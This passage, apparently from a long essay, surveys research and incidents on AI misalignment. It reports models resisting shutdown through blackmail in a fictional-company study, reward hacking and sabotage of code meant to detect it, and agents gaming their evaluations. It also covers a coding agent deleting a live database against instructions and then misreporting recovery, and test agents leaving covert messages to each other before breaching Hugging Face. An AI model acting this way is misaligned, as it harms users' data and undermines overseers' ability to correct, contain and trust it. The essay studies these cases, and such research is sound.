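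To distinguish a wrong aim from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a "device" that responds to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the agent explanation gives the path a higher probability, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), and the system still earns little reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralisation. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid and calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complicated environments, and they did not apply it to the CoinRun agent.

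These are small systems playing simple games, and the researchers planted the coincidence on purpose, so the results don't show how often such failures happen. They do show that a system can go wrong while everything in it works as it did in training. The physicists after Castle Bravo had a miscalculation to correct, but CoinRun's developers could only add levels where the coincidence didn't hold. To do that, they first had to notice the coincidence, as the trainers of the Soviet anti-tank dogs would have had to notice the one in the dogs' training.

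### From insecure code to harmful advice

Language models can learn things that go much further beyond their training examples. *Fine-tuning* is extra training that adapts a finished model with a fairly small set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026; first reported in February 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. For example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everybody on the computer permission to change the copy.

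The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested that a bored user take expired medicines and that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

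Betley and colleagues used three comparison sets to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly harmful. Nor did models trained to comply with harmful requests, although these helped users do harm when asked. In the third set, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Models trained on this set didn't become broadly harmful either, so the code alone can't have caused the problem. They suggest that the difference came from the intent the examples implied, since somebody who quietly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, unlike somebody who supplies it for a lesson.

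The researchers got a similar effect by training a model on numbers. They instructed one model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the results. The trained model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions had the same format as the number exercises.

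Comparing a language model to an engineered device makes it very hard to predict that training on one subject can change the model's answers on others. A car's brakes still work if the factory fits a weak door lock, because the brakes and the lock are separate parts. In a language model, the same numbers contribute to many kinds of answer, and training adjusts them all without separating them by subject.

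But the result is easy to exaggerate. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions, and they warn that such tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. They describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". The model gives alarming answers on many subjects without working towards anything in particular, unlike a hypothetical machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. It also still refuses most openly harmful requests.

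### Old bird names and cheating on tests

Harmless training data can have surprisingly broad effects. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to use the names that an 1838 book gave to about 200 bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century about 60 per cent of the time, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. Training on the birds' modern names didn't have this effect.

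In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified him, but the trained model took on Hitler's identity and gave harmful answers on other subjects. They also trained a model on the kindly aims of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. The training contained only good behaviour, but when they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous aims of that film's robot.

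An inspector can learn a good deal about a bomb by checking every component, but someone who checked the 90 facts one at a time would have approved all of them. The researchers designed these sets to produce strange results, and a developer would have little reason to train a model on Hitler's tastes. An attacker who can add examples to a company's training data might have a reason to do so.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examines a more ordinary source of trouble, *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a method that defeats the purpose of the scoring. For example, a program can exit early with a signal that falsely indicates that all the tests passed. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training where they knew the tricks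 would work.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to cheating on code. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. After standard safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent. This is the same problem as in CoinRun. If the safety training contains only chats, a model earns the same reward for being harmless in chats as for being harmless everywhere.

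The study is more realistic than the insecure-code experiment because the tasks were real and the model discovered by trial which tricks earned reward, but less realistic in that the researchers told the model about the tricks and selected vulnerable tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder result from a similar experiment at OpenAI. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Learning to cheat therefore affected other behavior in both studies, but it doesn't always affect every kind of behavior.

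### Does training strengthen a character the model already has?

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why narrow training has such broad effects. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents each list as a combination of a few patterns from a stock of 2.1 million. Many of these patterns, or *features*, are active in recognisable kinds of text, such as sarcastic reviews.

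The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance and looked for features, or patterns in the model's activations, that had become more active. From the 1,000 that had increased most, they picked the ten with the most influence on harmful answers. The most influential was one they call the "toxic persona", which is usually active in text where morally questionable characters are speaking. When they added this pattern to the activations of the original GPT-4o, it began to give harmful answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made harmful answers rarer. In their main comparison, the feature had also increased more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

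They propose that a model learns from its first training text to write as many different characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning it on thousands of pieces of bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because this improves the model's performance on all the examples at once. That character would also say other harmful things, so the model would start saying them too. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models by rewarding bad answers, giving them a score for each attempt but no examples to copy. A score contains very little information, but the training still produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the models had already learned most of the character. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

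Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features. In four openly available models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Artificially strengthening individual features raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 62 per cent. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

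If this account is right, some of what a model may do comes from text its developers never read, and a small amount of training can bring it out. A bomb's fuel can also react unexpectedly, as Castle Bravo's did, but that reaction does not bring a range of related behaviour with it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any harmful training, they ran the training data and 822 prompts from real chats through the models and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the training data. After the training, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and data, compared with −0.07 before the training. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts the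 harmfulness of answers to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that worked best.

They also rewrote the training examples without changing the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return the same advice. These format changes cut the rate of harmful answers by 52.5 per cent on average. A complete switch of character shouldn't depend so much on format. The models also did not all share one internal pattern of misalignment. The patterns from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made it *more* harmful.

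The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues found ten influential features, several of them related to sarcasm. Different training sets strengthened different features, and the insecure code set differed from the rest. Their evidence that the features affect behaviour comes from intervening on them directly, so a correlation can't refute it. The results of Li and colleagues count heavily against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere. These results also make AI look somewhat more like an engineered device, because a developer who can estimate before training how far a behaviour will spread can choose different data. But the developer still has to suspect the data and know which questions to test.

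### How robust is the effect?

Other attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, mainly at the largest sizes. Betley and colleagues also found more emergent misalignment in stronger models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 training sets and found no clear relationship with size. That study did not repeat all 104 combinations with different random starting points, so some of the variation between models may be due to chance.

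It also found that a model's overall rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Deception increased fairly consistently across models, and some models with low overall rates had changed a great deal in particular behaviours. All the models became less coherent, and some became less capable, so some of the apparent malice could come from damage to their general competence.

This inconsistency weakens the claim that narrow bad training will reliably make a model malicious, but it doesn't make models more like engineered devices, whose faults are easier to predict. An engineer who installs the same faulty switch in two bombs of the same design can expect similar failures, and can work out from the drawings how a different design would respond. The same 6,000 examples may corrupt one model and barely affect another, and researchers disagree about whether model size is the reason.

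### Repairing what training has done

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good code. After 120 examples, it gave harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 per cent, although it did less to stop the model writing insecure code. So good behaviour also spreads from one subject to another. Mixing in enough good data prevented the problem, and misalignment became visible only when about a quarter of the health examples or three quarters of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, so monitoring it might give developers an early warning.

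Some of these quick recoveries may be superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples repaired the model, and it then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared and they could make the model misbehave again. This shows that a model can appear to have learned better judgement when training has changed something as superficial as the length of its answers. It doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier result, which came from a different model and different data.

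Another approach, called *inoculation prompting*, changes the instructions during training. When the training examples contain bad behaviour that developers can't remove, they add an instruction to behave that way, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. This works much like the comparison set in which users asked for insecure code. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction already makes the model produce the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

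A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches the mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on 5 per cent of tasks normally and on 80 per cent when told to cheat, and that the rewards push the rate up to 90 per cent in either case. Ordinary training raises normal cheating from 5 to 90 per cent. Training with the instruction raises the rate by only 10 points, and if half of that increase carries over to normal use, the model ends up cheating on 10 per cent of tasks there. The theory also implies that the instructions that produce the most cheating before training should prevent the most afterwards, so developers could choose between instructions before training. However, useful skills learned under the instruction may also carry over only partly.

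In its study of reward hacking, Anthropic trained a model on the coding tasks with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Describing a valve's fault as acceptable would not make the valve safer. This remedy makes sense only for a system that learns from what its examples imply, so its success is good evidence that comparing AI to a device misses something important.

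Inoculation has side effects, though. A model may still show the behaviour when something in a conversation resembles the training instruction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a test in which inoculation made two of six models more willing to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. It also cites work on three remedies used in commercial training, which reduced misalignment overall, but particular prompts, including harmless ones, could still trigger it. A developer who tests without those prompts will wrongly think the misalignment is gone.

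### Automating the repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence about repair. The researchers had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief). Emergent misalignment was not one of the ten. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests but none of the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them.

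The best-scoring method improved on the untrained model in the secret test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they largely preserved the models' general abilities in mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. On the seven failures for which 28 human researchers proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this comparison is unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

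These methods reduce the failures but do not eliminate them. In one set of trials on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Agents that optimised for only one test failed to find methods that worked elsewhere, as CoinRun would suggest. When there are several different tests, a method that only suits the quirks of one scores badly on the rest.

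Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The audit covered the same ten failures that the agent was targeting, so it gives little evidence about any others.

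Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated at the research itself in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods that the paper reports came from cheating. The count includes only the cases that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation.

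So developers can repair learned systems, often quickly and without understanding exactly what went wrong inside. Such a repair may correct the behavior without removing its cause, and it depends on somebody having noticed the failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research also has no clear score, and that people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors in it. If they did, developers would release a model they wrongly believed they had fixed.

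## Experiments on whether AI models pursue lasting goals

The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code were not pursuing a goal, so a developer who finds behaviour like theirs can try to train it away and has no reason to expect the model to resist. A model with a lasting goal would be harder to correct, like the payment agent that keeps looking for another route. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change a model's circumstances and see whether the same goal still explains its behaviour.

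### Blackmail in a fictional company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to email at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model works for a firm called Summit Bridge and has instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learns from the emails that the firm is switching to a global strategy and that an executive named Kyle Johnson will shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair, but nobody tells the model to use this against him.

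Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless tried to blackmail Johnson in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Typically the model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a control condition, the firm kept its American strategy and had no plan to replace the model. No model blackmailed anyone in that condition, so knowing about the affair was not enough to lead to blackmail.

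The researchers also tried a version in which the firm shared the model's assigned goal but still planned to replace it. Some models still resorted to blackmail, which is harder to explain. Instrumental convergence gives a model a reason to resist a shutdown that threatens its goal, but here the goal was to promote American industry, and a replacement could have done that just as well. Those models may have had some tendency to keep themselves running. Or they may have learned from fiction that a character who knows a secret and faces a deadline usually uses the secret.

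In another variation, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, developers will underestimate how badly they behave outside tests. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so runs already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to include the statement that the scenario was real.

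A model's written reasoning can also fail to show what influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

These blackmail rates are for models from the first half of 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever behaved this way in similar scenarios. But the model also often wrote that it was being tested, so its good behaviour is hard to interpret.

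The study is weak evidence that AI models pursue lasting goals, because the prompt supplied the goal and each run was short. It is better evidence that models can find their own methods of pursuing a goal. Nobody at Summit Bridge had chosen blackmail, and the models arrived at it from the contents of a mailbox, whereas a homing torpedo has only the method its designers gave it.

### Are researchers reading too much into it?

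Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compare research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers thought she had combined the two signs to name an animal she hadn't seen before. But she might have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

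The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim also seemed to have learned that making many signs for food and tickling, without any grammar, would eventually get him the treat. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

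Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and uses words such as "pretend" or "want" too freely. Prompts can also cue the behavior being studied, as trainers cued the signs made by Nim the chimpanzee. In one study, researchers told models that nothing mattered except their goal, which they should achieve "at all costs", and then let them discover that their developers had a different goal. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism, but they may have been following the instruction.

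Researchers distinguish *capability*, what a model can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. If a model deceives someone because the researchers told it to, the experiment shows only capability. Studies of propensity need prompts that leave the choice open, which are hard to write. For example, researchers still disagree about whether models that interfered with a shutdown command were resisting it or had received unclear instructions about whether to finish their task first.

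The blackmail study meets some of these objections. Anthropic reported rates over many runs rather than a few striking transcripts, and its control condition showed that models don't simply blackmail anyone whose secrets they learn. But the scenario still pushed the models towards blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to prevent the shutdown, and the affair served no purpose in the plot except as material for blackmail.

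Defenders of such experiments can compare them to crash tests, which show what happens when a car hits a wall without estimating how often drivers do. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the scenes are unrealistic, but crash tests are informative because metal bends the same way on a test track as on a road. A model may respond differently to an obvious test than to a real mailbox, and the gap between 55.1 and 6.5 per cent is a reason to suspect that it does.

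Summerfield and colleagues consider scheming plausible. They point out that training text contains many human schemes, which models could copy, and that agents already set themselves intermediate goals, as when a coding agent decides to download a software library. But they argue that many of the experiments are not rigorous enough to show whether models scheme.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

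If a model keeps the same goal across situations, many of its different choices should reflect that goal. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and calculated how often each model chose each outcome.

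They then estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. Because answers vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula can fit a model's choices well only if those choices are fairly consistent with one another.

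Larger models had more consistent preferences. One test measures how often preferences are circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered by tossing a coin would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. They rated intermediate situations by the outcomes likely to follow, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

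Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences were reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to rate an outcome lower if it gave an AI power through physical force.

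Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". But nearly all their evidence consists of answers to questions. A model may consistently say it prefers a parrot and never do anything to obtain one. The researchers also tested whether models chose their highest-rated option in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest model did so more than 60 per cent of the time. These results are still only answers, and in more than a third of cases the answer could differ from the supposed preference.

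The method can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model always answers "A", whatever the options are. Averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50 per cent, so the analysis treats the model as indifferent when it is responding to the letter. A model that is indifferent between two groups of people also cannot answer that it is indifferent, because it has to pick one.

Later in 2025, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell published *Randomness, Not Representation*, which tested how well such results hold up when the questions change. They found that leading models' preferences were highly unstable across formats, and that small choices of method could change a study's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues could be right that the answers are orderly within one format. But a goal that explains behaviour across changed circumstances should at least persist when the wording changes, so this result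 counts against treating the estimated utilities as goals.

### How hard do models try?

Developers want AI agents to pursue the goals that users give them, and researchers can measure how fully they do so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by using all their abilities. This differs from the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour and so gives a low score to a system that tries hard but lacks skill. In simplified notation, the new score is

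$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_{\max}-R_0}$$

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random and R<sub>max</sub> is the estimated result if the model used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 18, and the model's towers average 17, it scores two thirds.

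The models could measure the blocks, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce this error to 0.2 centimetres. The researchers first tested how accurately a model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then used the errors from this test to simulate how tall a tower the model should be able to build.

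Most models did not use their full abilities. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and often built the wrong tower as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it up to its full abilities, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

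The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, including one in which the model could either rebuild a tower that kept falling down or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. A gun has no such property, because no part of it decides how much effort to put into a shot.

These results fit Grace's picture of systems that push towards a goal without pursuing it relentlessly. However, the experiments ran in March and April 2025, covered only block-stacking, and left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their actions. They also measured only how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, for example, and a model that follows this training will seem to put little effort into measuring blocks. A low score therefore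 doesn't show that a model has no goals of its own, since it may be balancing the assigned goal against another one.

### Consistent errors and random errors

If a model fails because it pursues the wrong goal, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask what kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They divided a model's error into *bias*, the part that stays the same over repeated attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They then calculated the share of the error that comes from variance, which they call *error-incoherence*:

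$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

They define these quantities in several ways. The simplest to calculate by hand writes each answer to a multiple-choice question as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others. If y is the correct answer, f is the answer on one attempt and f̂ is the average over many attempts, then

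$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\lVert y-\hat f\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat f-f\rVert^2$$

Suppose a question has three options and A is correct. A model that always answers B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between that average and the correct answer, (1, 0, 0), is 2, and the model's answers never vary, so all its error is bias. A model that answers A nine times in ten and otherwise B has an average answer of (0.9, 0.1, 0), which is much closer to the correct answer.

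| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

A high error-incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model is often wrong. The last model in the table has the highest score but makes the fewest errors.

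Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although about as accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

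Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As they made these models larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

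Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers train by mistake, for example by rewarding cheating on tests. Such a mistake would produce consistent errors, and they believe their tasks were largely free of it. They therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking.

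If they are right, AI has more in common with older technologies than the blackmail study suggests, because methods for controlling ordinary accidents would help. The two-person rule for missiles, for example, relies on errors being independent, which is true of a model's random errors but not its consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts but leaves the bias unchanged. For the model in the last row of the table, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.018, while the bias term would stay at 0.02. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

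### Disputes over incoherence

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one, since a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more so, and that the abstract emphasised the exceptions.

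One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which they revised, but defended the paper. He thinks a powerful model whose errors vary is safer than one whose errors are consistent, because its bad actions are less likely to build on one another across copies or over time.

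That defence has a gap, because the paper measures whether attempts resemble each other, while a dangerous plan needs to be coherent only within a single attempt. Suppose a model in the blackmail study blackmails Johnson in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing wrong. By the arithmetic in the table, 90 per cent of its error is variance, so it looks like a system prone to random accidents. But within that one run it may read the emails, choose a threat, write it and send it before the deadline, with each step serving the same end. Companies also run models so many times that rare behaviour will occur somewhere.

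Varied behavior can even be part of a good strategy. One commenter pointed out that the best way to play many games is to choose moves at random with the right probabilities, since a predictable player is easy to beat. A model that played this way perfectly would appear highly inconsistent.

Another critic questioned the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, long attempts would vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation would remain, but it would be weak evidence of how models lose track of their goals.

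One commenter carefully defended the paper, arguing that people who fear misalignment often expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a model should fail competently and consistently, as the CoinRun agent did. If capable models fail inconsistently, that counts somewhat against the fear. The commenter thought a fair summary would call the results extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, which seems about right.

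Inconsistent failures may have different causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent sometimes loses track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, and sometimes never looks for information that would have revealed a danger. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent the first failure, and prompting the agent to ask for more information should prevent the second. If the agent still does harm, the problem is more likely its values. Nobody had tried this test when the post appeared, but it is useful because the failures need different remedies. A reminder would help an agent that forgets a rule, but would do little about one that knows the rule and has a reason to break it.

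RobertM also wrote that a model hiding its aims could look friendly and inconsistent while researchers were measuring it. The paper's authors replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But it would show up only if the measurements included a situation in which the model acted on its hidden aim. The CoinRun agent, which wasn't deceiving anyone, would have shown almost no bias on its training levels, because the coin was always at the end.

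For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task is becoming a weaker sign that a model has the intended goal. The paper therefore tests what agents do and also examines the patterns inside them.

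## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

AI agents have also damaged real systems, sometimes in ordinary use but most seriously while companies were testing how well their models could break into computers. Nobody designed these incidents to distinguish between explanations, so it helps to ask three questions about each. Did a person intend the harm? Did a component or configuration fail? Did the system, in pursuit of some aim, choose harmful steps that nobody had asked for? In GTG-1002 people clearly intended the harm, and at Goldsboro the only problem was failed components. If AI is like a weapon, its incidents should resemble one of these two.

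### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

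The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked. The deletion didn't advance Lemkin's project or any other known aim. The agent could delete the data because it had write access to the live database while developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development and live databases separate. This is a good fix for a simple accident, since there is no reason to think the agent would try to reach the live database once its access was removed.

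### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know at the time whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

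The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards its customers' models run with, to measure the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 per cent came from those 198.

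OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records over six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public.

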